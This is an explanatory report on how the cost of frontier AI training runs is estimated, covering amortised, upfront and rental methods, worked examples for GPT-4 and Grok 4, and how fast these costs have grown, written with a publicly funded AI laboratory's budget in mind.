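# The cost of frontier AI training runs, and what a public AI laboratory would need to pay for them

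## What is being paid for when a frontier AI model is trained?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, acquire their abilities through a long computation called training. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, measured by the computing resources, or "compute", it uses. Private companies carry out most of these runs, but some researchers think states should build a laboratory of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of several states could feasibly produce frontier models, and that those states need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, economies and national security.

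A government considering a public AI laboratory needs to know how much to budget and whether waiting will raise the cost. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a 2024 proposal from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, put the initial investment at $15 billion or more. The Initiative expected that sum to multiply every year if the laboratory was to stay at the frontier.

To judge a figure like this, one has to know what the money buys, over what period, and out of what kind of fund.

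### The training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice means a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares its output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. All of this is arithmetic, and training is expensive because there is so much of it.

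Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers train the network on an enormous and varied collection of text, images or other data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still hard to use in practice.

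Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues class post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. They add that models need extra compute during training to learn to reason step by step before answering. A cost figure for pre-training alone therefore probably leaves out more of the total cost for a reasoning model than it did for earlier models.

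The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count pre-training and post-training together as one final run. They count a base model's compute only once if a company releases both the base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. The compute for this work and for the final run is called R&D compute, as distinct from the compute used to serve users. Developing a model therefore costs more than its final training run, and a laboratory that budgeted only for that run would run out of money before starting it.

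### The cluster

No single chip could finish a frontier run in a human lifetime, so developers split the arithmetic across thousands of chips. The chips, the servers that hold them and the network between the servers form a cluster. Each chip works on a share of the data, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results as the weights change. A slow network would leave expensive chips idle, so developers also spend a sizeable amount on fast networking.

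The need for speed also determines how the equipment is laid out. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia that holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. The rack stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly draw around a tenth of that. Air cannot carry away so much heat from so small a space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The computing equipment is by far the largest expense in the data centre, ahead of the buildings, power supply and cooling.

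*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the compute cost of training frontier models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. On average, 44% of the cost went on AI chips, 29% on the rest of the servers (including the seller's markup), 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. The split is approximate because the researchers had few server prices to work from, and it leaves out the data centre building, its staff and maintenance.

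### Why compute dominates the bill

Compute is the main cost at the AI companies whose accounts are at least partly known, even though AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the technology industry. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares Anthropic in the United States with MiniMax and Z.ai in China. Each company spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

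The share, calculated from figures Epoch AI collected, was about 70% of spending at Anthropic in 2025, 57% at MiniMax in the first nine months of that year and 62% at Z.ai in the first half. The two Chinese companies published their numbers when they listed on the stock exchange. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI considers them somewhat speculative.

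Part of this compute is used to serve paying users, which a public laboratory might do on a much smaller scale or not at all. For R&D compute alone, the share is 42% at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, still more than any other item in the accounts. Staff can account for a larger share, though. For four well-known models from 2020 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs, including the equity that employees receive as pay. A public laboratory has no equity to offer, and would have to make up the difference in salary or accept that some candidates will go elsewhere.

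### Counting compute in FLOP

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a unit of speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second.

An invented cluster shows how the two fit together. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Chips rarely run at top speed, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, so assume that they average 30% of it. A run of three months lasts about 7.9 million seconds. The total is then

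20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 7.9 million ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

One of these chips on its own would need 5,000 years for the same work.

A FLOP total is a quantity of work and has no fixed price. The same total costs less on a newer chip that does more computing per dollar, and more on a cluster that is idle much of the time. To convert FLOP into a cost, estimators need the type of chip, the date and an assumption about utilisation.

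### Upfront cost and amortised cost

Suppose the invented cluster costs $1 billion, including its chips, servers and networking. This upfront cost is the price of buying everything the run uses.

The cluster can still be used after the run ends. If its useful life is four years, a three-month run uses up one sixteenth of that life, so the amortised hardware cost is one sixteenth of $1 billion, or $62.5 million. If the cluster draws 30 megawatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for the run costs about $5 million. The amortised cost of the run, including both hardware and energy, is therefore about $68 million.

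So one person can say that this run cost $1 billion and another that it cost $68 million, and both are right. Cottier and colleagues find that upfront costs are roughly ten to a hundred times amortised costs. The ratio depends on when the run takes place and how long it lasts. They recommend amortised cost for studying the long-run economics of training and using models, and upfront cost for judging how much capital a newcomer must raise and how much it puts at risk.

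A public laboratory that starts from nothing is such a newcomer. Before its first run, it must either raise the $1 billion or find a cluster owner who will rent to it. Renting takes less capital at the start, but for as long as the laboratory rents, it pays a price per chip-hour that covers the owner's equipment, energy and profit.

The amortised figure also depends on how long the cluster is assumed to last. The hardware cost of the same run is $83 million with a three-year life and $50 million with a five-year life. Chips lose value mostly because newer ones do more for the same money, long before they break down. Cottier and colleagues therefore reduce the hardware's value at the rate that chips improve, and leave out breakdowns as a minor effect.

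The second assumption is that somebody uses the cluster for the other 45 months. A company fills that time with experiments, later models and services to customers. If a state bought a cluster for a single run and then left it idle, the run would cost the full $1 billion, minus the resale value of the equipment.

### Growth factor and doubling time

Estimates of how quickly costs rise use several units. The simplest is the growth factor, the number by which a cost is multiplied each year. If a run costs $100 million one year and its successor costs $300 million the next, the growth factor is 3. At that pace, a run three years after the first would cost 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much.

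The doubling time expresses the same growth in months. If a cost grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is g<sup>t</sup> times its starting value. Setting g<sup>t</sup> equal to 2, solving for t and converting to months gives

months to double = 12 × ln 2 / ln(g).

For g = 3, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. Some researchers prefer orders of magnitude per year, the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor, so tenfold growth in a year is one order of magnitude. Readers can switch between all three measures on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard.

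A cost's growth factor is its percentage rise divided by 100, plus one. A 100% rise therefore doubles the cost, a 500% rise multiplies it by 6, and a 1,000% rise multiplies it by 11.

| Growth factor per year | The same growth as a yearly rise | Months to double | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 12.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 200% | 7.6 | 27 |
| 5 | 400% | 5.2 | 125 |
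| 6 | 500% | 4.6 | 216 |
| 10 | 900% | 3.6 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,000% | 3.5 | 1,331 |

Writers on AI costs mix percentage increases and multiples, sometimes within a paragraph. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative expects the cost of training runs to grow "500-1000% annually" and the laboratory's funding to grow "5-10 times annually", as if these were the same range. Read literally, growth of 500-1000% multiplies the cost by 6 to 11 each year. At the lower ends of the two ranges, the difference makes the cost after three years 73% higher (216 times the starting sum rather than 125 times).

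### Kinds of funding

A sum such as $15 billion can also mean very different things depending on how the laboratory holds and spends it.

An endowment is capital that an institution invests and keeps, so that the returns pay its costs indefinitely. At a 4% annual return, $15 billion would provide $600 million a year. A spend-down fund is capital that the institution uses up over a fixed number of years. The same $15 billion spread over five years would provide $3 billion a year, plus interest on the unspent balance.

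With yearly appropriations, a parliament funds the laboratory in each budget. The state does not have to find a large sum in advance, but the laboratory cannot be sure of next year's money when it signs a contract for chips. In project finance, lenders and investors pay for a single project and are repaid from its income, so the laboratory must have something to sell.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative calls its $15 billion an "initial endowment" but plans to raise it mainly through project finance, whose investors expect to be repaid. Money spent on chips also earns no investment return, so the $15 billion could not support the laboratory indefinitely as an endowment would.

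## How is the cost of a single training run estimated?

Developers of frontier models rarely publish what a training run cost. Most of the dollar figures in circulation come from outsiders, who work out how much computing a run took and then put a price on it. Some calculate the amortised cost to an owner of the cluster. Others use what a cloud provider would have charged for the same chips over the same hours. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the two methods give about $40 million and $78 million respectively.

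### The amortised method

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University describe the owner's calculation in detail. They start with the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives chip-hours, so 1,000 chips running for 100 hours make 100,000 chip-hours. If a developer discloses only the training compute, dividing the FLOP total by the speed the chips actually reached also gives the chip-hours.

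They then price the hardware. A chip needs a server and a network around it, so they scale up its price twice:

cost per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor.

The server factor covers the other processors, the memory, the links between chips inside a server and the seller's markup. Cottier and colleagues divided the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers by the price of eight loose chips. They found ratios of 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66 for three generations of chip, and they use an average of 1.64 for all other hardware. The network factor is 1.23, based on an estimate that the network between servers makes up 19% of a cluster's price.

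The next step is depreciation, which follows the rate at which chips improve. The paper puts that rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so hardware keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two:

value per chip at the start of the run = cost per chip ÷ 10<sup>0.14 × years since the chip became available</sup>.

The run then bears the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32.

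Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours into chip-years. The 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, which is the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when the run begins. For simplicity, the formula treats that rate as constant. Over a full year this gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%, but the difference is negligible for most runs because they are much shorter.

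Energy comes last:

energy cost = chip-hours × peak power per chip × average share of peak × building overhead × electricity price.

Peak power here includes the chip's share of its server. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPUs draw an average of 75% of their peak power during training. Cooling and power distribution add 10% in the data centres of the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere.

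### GPT-4 as an example

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, on Nvidia's A100 chip. The A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and its server factor is 1.66. With its share of the servers and the network, each chip therefore cost

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600,

twice the price of the chip alone.

Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's upfront cost at $800 million and its amortised cost at $40 million. They don't give the number of chips or the length of the run, but their totals imply both. At $30,600 per chip, $800 million corresponds to about 26,000 chips, and a three-month run on that many chips would have an amortised cost close to their figure.

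Such a run would have started in May 2022. Cottier and colleagues assume that buyers receive a new GPU 90 days after its launch, which for the A100 means August 2020, 1.75 years before the run. By May 2022 each chip's share of the cluster was worth 57% of its original cost, or $17,400. Three months on 26,000 chips come to 57 million chip-hours, or 6,500 chip-years. The hardware cost is

$17,400 × 6,500 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million.

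If each chip with its share of the server draws at most 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds

57 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 ≈ $3 million.

The total is $39 million, or about 69 cents per chip-hour.

The $40 million figure is lower than the $800 million one mostly because the run was short and used up only about 8% of the hardware's remaining value. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that the hardware had already lost 43% of its value before the run began. That assumption is open to question, because the A100's price fell only 17% between 2020 and 2022, from $15,000 to $12,500. At the 2022 price, the same calculation gives about $56 million for the run. This higher figure is a better estimate for a laboratory that bought its cluster just before training.

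Chips' average share of 44% is a share of only the final run's hardware and energy cost. For GPT-4 and three other models, Cottier and colleagues also calculated shares of the whole development cost, which includes experiments and research staff. Server components account for 15–22% of that cost, the network between servers for 9–13%, energy for 2–6%, chips for roughly a quarter, and staff for the rest.

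### The rental method

The rental calculation has one step:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour.

Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud provider its developer most likely used, and took the price dated closest to when the developer would have obtained the chips. By default they used the rate for a three-year commitment, because it seemed closest to what a developer would pay. Quotes they had requested from several providers showed that actual prices could be well below the published ones.

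In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that rental costs were about twice amortised costs on average for the models they studied. They explain that the provider's flat hourly rate includes energy and networking. It must also cover the building, staff, idle hours and a profit. Most frontier developers avoid some of these costs because they own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company. GPT-4's rental figure of $78 million, spread over 57 million chip-hours, implies about $1.37 per chip-hour, twice the owner's cost of 69 cents.

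Cottier and colleagues therefore call the rental figure an overestimate for most frontier models. It may be the more realistic of the two for a public laboratory without its own cluster, because the laboratory would pay rent.

The $78 million comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The blog Smart AI Trends (2026) repeats the figure alongside $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The blog captions these figures as including research and development, but Cottier and colleagues, who worked on the estimates for the 2024 edition of the Index, describe those estimates as rental costs of training runs.

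| Model | Upfront cost | Amortised cost | Rental cost | Cost from developers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $800M | $40M | $78M | none |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | – | $30M | $191M | none |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | – | $0.7M | $1.5M | $2.0M |
| BLOOM-176B (BigScience) | about $12M | $0.8M | $2.0M | about $1.2M |

All four models date from 2022 and 2023, so their costs are out of date. The table includes the two small ones because their developers published enough information to check the methods. Meta's team recorded 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised estimate for that run is 65% too low, and the rental estimate is 25% too low.

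BLOOM came from an open research project with a grant of about €3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of $1.2 million, between the two estimates. Its upfront cost in the table is for 384 chips at the A100 price above. The amortised method underestimated the cost in both cases. The two models each cost a few million dollars at most, so they are weak evidence about runs a hundred times larger, but the researchers could make this comparison only for these two.

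Cottier and colleagues estimate with 90% confidence that the true cost of a training run on GPUs is between 0.3 and 4 times their amortised estimate. For GPT-4, which they put at $40 million, that means between $12 million and $160 million. The largest source of error is the number of chip-hours, which is uncertain by a factor of three. Estimates of upfront cost are more certain, within a factor of two for GPUs, because they do not depend on how long the run lasted.

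The depreciation rate affects the estimates much less. Using 0.18 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.14 raises them by 10% on average, and using 0.10 lowers them by 15%. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023, so updating the rate would change the cost estimates little.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The calculation requires the number of chips used, which outsiders seldom know for the newest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing the number of weights, the amount of training data and the training time for several of their largest models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes what researchers can do instead.

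If researchers know the size of the model and of its training data, they can calculate the number of operations directly. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments processed. If they know which chips were used and for how long, they can multiply the total chip-time by the chip's top speed and by a utilisation rate, typically 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation the run used about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

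When neither method is possible, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find how much compute a given score would normally require. This estimate can be too high, because a developer with unusually good methods needs less compute to reach the same score.

Epoch AI grades its entries by how far off they might be. A "Confident" entry may be off by a factor of up to 3 in either direction, a "Likely" entry by up to 10 and a "Speculative" entry by up to 31. GPT-4's entry is "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The grade reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, weights and data), so the compute figure may be more accurate than the grade suggests.

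Turning FLOP into dollars adds another layer of uncertainty. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

One estimate for Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a top speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then costs between $12 million and $56 million, nearly a fivefold spread even if the FLOP count is exactly right. A public laboratory would know these numbers for its own cluster, so it would need outsiders' estimates mainly to decide how large a run it has to match.

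Google trains its models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which have no purchase price because Google has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues instead made a low and a high estimate of the cost of the TPU v4, the chip used to train Gemini Ultra. The low estimate, about $2,200, is scaled down from the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia chip and leaves out Google's design costs. The high estimate, about $12,100, is scaled down from the price of a comparable GPU and includes Nvidia's profit. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200.

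That guess is a large part of why the amortised estimate for Gemini Ultra is only $30 million, even though the run used more compute than GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues also noted in the first version of their paper that the TPU v4 had been out for two years when Google trained the model, by which time their formula had removed more than half of the chip's value. Cloud prices reflect neither Google's low production cost nor that write-down, so the estimate based on them is about six times as high, at $191 million. Google probably spent closer to $30 million, while anyone else would have paid closer to $191 million for the same run.

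The method also assumes that a run keeps its chips fairly busy from a start date to an end date, but reinforcement learning breaks this assumption. During reinforcement learning the model must generate many answers, and generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units much less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, one FLOP of reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one FLOP of pre-training under the first range and 7 times as much under the second. The end date may also be unclear, since developers can keep training a model after its release and publish the improved versions under new names.

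The same practice makes it hard to assign costs to individual models. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini presumably grew out of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI assumes that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the base models' compute, and it uses a range of 1% to 100% for later updates of GPT-4o. If o1's cost includes only the additional training, o1 looks very cheap. If it also includes the pre-training of the base model, adding it to GPT-4o's cost counts that pre-training twice. Epoch AI's database includes the base model in each entry, so anyone who adds up entries to find a company's total has to remove the duplicates first.

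### Models of 2025 and 2026

Estimates exist for a few closed models of 2025, whose developers keep the weights private. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP count, so it used the rental method directly. It estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The chip count draws on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another group's estimate.

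Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and multiplying the three high values gives $1.2 billion. The geometric midpoint is about $390 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, and a billion dollars is near the top of the estimates from Epoch AI's ranges.

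The most complete public estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and that it cost $490 million by either method. The rental method assumes about $2 per chip-hour. In the amortised method, electricity costs roughly $40 million, which leaves about $1.80 per chip-hour for the hardware.

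The methods no longer differ by a factor of two for Grok 4, probably because Epoch AI used a market rate, while the 2024 paper relied on published cloud prices. Their agreement doesn't test the estimate of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same one. Epoch AI derived that estimate from what was known about Grok 3 and from vague statements by xAI about how far it had scaled up, and describes the uncertainty as significant.

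A newer model does not always have a more expensive final run. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though probably more to develop it when experiments are included. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

There is much less evidence for the closed models of 2026. No published estimate has been found of the training cost of any closed flagship model from that year, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists work from May to November 2026 on chip sales, data centres, revenue and company spending, but none of it estimates the cost of a single run. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that sum also covers experiments and serving customers.

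Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. In July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The database covers only some models, so the chart probably flattens at the end more because estimates are missing than because spending levelled off. If the cost of the largest runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, a mid-2026 successor to Grok 4 would have cost about $1.7 billion.

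## How fast has the cost of the largest training runs been rising?

Researchers at Epoch AI have published growth rates for the cost of the largest training runs that range from 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies the cost by 80 and the higher one by 525. Much of the difference between the rates probably comes from which models and years the researchers counted.

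### The 2024 estimate

In 2024 Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They started with 276 notable models released between October 2015 and December 2023 with training compute estimates. They kept the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when released, and fitted a trend line to their costs.

The fit is log-linear. If a cost multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the logarithm plotted against the date is a straight line:

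log<sub>10</sub>(cost) = a + b × date.

Real costs scatter around such a line. A regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so costs grow by a factor of 10<sup>b</sup> each year. Cottier and colleagues found a slope of 0.38, which is a growth factor of 10<sup>0.38</sup>, or about 2.4 per year.

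In an invented example, three runs cost $10 million in 2020, $30 million in 2021 and $40 million in 2022. The fitted growth factor is 2.0 a year, although the cost tripled in the first year and rose by only a third in the second. The 2021 figure doesn't affect the slope, because it is the middle of three evenly spaced points. But if the 2022 run cost $80 million, the growth factor would be 2.8. Points at the ends of the period have the most influence, so errors in the newest estimates distort a trend more than errors in the middle.

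The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth factor of 2.4 runs from 2.0 to 2.9. Over eight years, costs would have risen about 250-fold at the low end and about 5,000-fold at the high end. Release date explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Part of the remaining variation arises because, at any moment, the tenth-largest run costs much less than the largest.

An error that changes every estimate by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth factor. That is why using cloud prices roughly doubles the estimated costs but gives nearly the same growth factor, 2.5. The growth factor also barely changed when Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate and the assumed start dates of training.

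Errors that affect only some models can change the slope of the line. When Cottier and colleagues left out the models that Google had trained on its own TPUs, whose cost they had to guess, the growth factor rose to about 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The line also fitted the remaining 22 models better. One plausible reason for the higher growth factor is that Google's Gemini Ultra, at the end of the period, has an unusually low estimated cost of $30 million, which pulls the line down. A public laboratory would have to buy chips at market prices, so 3.0 is probably the more relevant estimate for it.

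### Which models count

Cottier and colleagues defined the frontier as a running top ten, and the growth factor stayed similar when they used the top three, five or twenty. It fell when they instead chose the models furthest above the general compute trend, because that rule leaves out many early models. They preferred a ranking because models outside the frontier cannot affect the ranking, so the result depends less on which small models the database includes.

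Training compute is easier to study over long periods than cost. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI examined how much the measured growth rate of compute depends on which models are included. For the running top ten models by training compute, it grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010. Growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers used far less compute than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until runs became large enough to need dedicated clusters.

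The growth factor of 4.2 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that learned to play the board game Go. They used enormous amounts of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. Including these two among the dozens of models lowers the annual growth factor after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3, because the trend line then starts from a much higher point.

The growth rate for language models is distorted in the opposite direction. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they began as small experiments and caught up with the largest models in other fields only around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest language models grew about 5-fold a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

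Epoch AI tested these rates on existing models, starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Growth of 4-fold a year would have put the largest run at 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5-fold would have put it at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But the trend would have been much harder to identify at the time, because data from before GPT-3 would have given growth factors between 3 and 7, depending on the choice of models.

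### The current estimate

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, lists training costs as growing 3.5-fold a year, or doubling every 6.6 months. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gives no start date for the cost figure and does not explain on the dashboard how it calculated it.

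*Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives an older Epoch AI figure that is still in circulation. Epoch AI's database page *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, has the same headline above a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. The two do not match, because a cost that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold a year, and one that grows 2.4-fold a year takes 9.5 months to double. The eight-month figure is closer to the fit without Google's chips.

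The compute figures help to explain where the 3.5 comes from. The cost of a run is its compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys, so the growth factors divide in the same way:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in chip performance per dollar = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4.

That is close to the dashboard's 3.5. Cottier and colleagues used an older rate of chip improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude or 1.38-fold a year, and dividing 5 by 1.38 gives 3.6. The dashboard's cost figure therefore fits language models since 2020 at either chip rate. With the AlphaGo systems included, compute grew more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year, and dividing that by 1.38 gives 2.4, the same as the 2024 estimate. Without those systems the result is 3.0. The match with the 2024 estimate may be partly a coincidence, because the periods aren't exactly the same, but it suggests that cost growth did not suddenly speed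 up after 2024. The newer figure seems to be higher mostly because it leaves out the years and systems that flattened the older trend.

The difference between 3.4 and 3.5 is small enough to come from rounding the 5. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for compute growth, and the interval for chips is 1.36 to 1.66. If the two errors are independent, cost growth could be from about 2.6-fold to 4.1-fold a year.

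The division also leaves out some real effects. The chip figure covers only chips, which make up less than half the cost of a run, and servers, networks and electricity may not have become cheaper at the same rate. The figure is also in constant dollars. In current dollars, chips improved 1.45-fold a year, which brings the quotient to almost exactly 3.45. But Epoch AI found that hardware utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year across the 22 models with an estimate, which would lower cost growth to about 3.1-fold.

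### Chips improve in jumps

Epoch AI calculated chip performance per dollar from sales of 24 types of chip from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. A log-linear fit to the twelve quarters gave the 49% yearly improvement. Most of the spending was on Nvidia chips, so the average mostly reflects Nvidia's prices.

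The improvement was very uneven. Until mid-2024, buyers mostly bought the same chip, the H100, and performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, came to account for most of the spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024.

If training compute grew 5-fold, the cost would rise 4.7-fold in a year when chips delivered 6% more compute per dollar, but only 2.5-fold in a year when they delivered twice as much. The yearly average is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a single purchase, because a public laboratory that bought its cluster just before a new generation of chips arrived would pay far more per FLOP than one that bought a year later.

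The 49% also includes chips that an outsider could not have bought at the listed cost. Google and Amazon design their own chips and mainly keep them for their own use or rent them out, so Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers 2.3 times as much. A laboratory that pays market prices would not get the TPU's full advantage.

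### Bigger clusters and longer runs

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, better chips or longer runs. Using more chips has been the most important of these since 2018, according to Epoch AI's database page. The distinction matters to a public laboratory because a longer run raises the amortised cost without requiring a larger cluster.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used in frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If total compute grows 5-fold a year, the remaining factor of about 2 comes mostly from longer runs. Dividing 2.4 by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips suggests that the price of the cluster has risen only about 1.6-fold a year, less than half as fast as the amortised cost.

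That is probably too low for upfront cost. Cottier and colleagues directly estimated the purchase price of the clusters behind 40 frontier models and found that it grew 2.5-fold a year up to 2023. They had expected about 2-fold, because training times had grown 1.2-fold a year, and attributed the discrepancy to differences between the sets of models. The electrical power of the clusters grew 2.2-fold a year, which also suggests that the clusters were growing quickly.

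Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data-centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Because chips have also improved, the cost of the chips has risen more slowly, by about 2.2-fold a year. Up to 2023, upfront and amortised costs rose about equally fast in Cottier and colleagues' data, at 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The estimates for the price of a cluster are all below the dashboard's 3.5-fold a year for training costs, so the capital a newcomer needs may not be growing at that rate.

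### GPT-5 and the missing estimates

The trend describes the runs that use the most compute, which do not always produce the best models. GPT-5 is the clearest exception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, which it applied to a smaller model. Every earlier GPT model had probably used more compute than the one before it.

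According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. Had GPT-5 followed that pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop scaling up pre-training for a while.

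Such a change barely affects a regression on the largest runs, because a model that uses less compute may fall outside the top five or ten and so drop out of the sample. The measured cost of the largest runs can then keep rising while the cost of the best available model falls.

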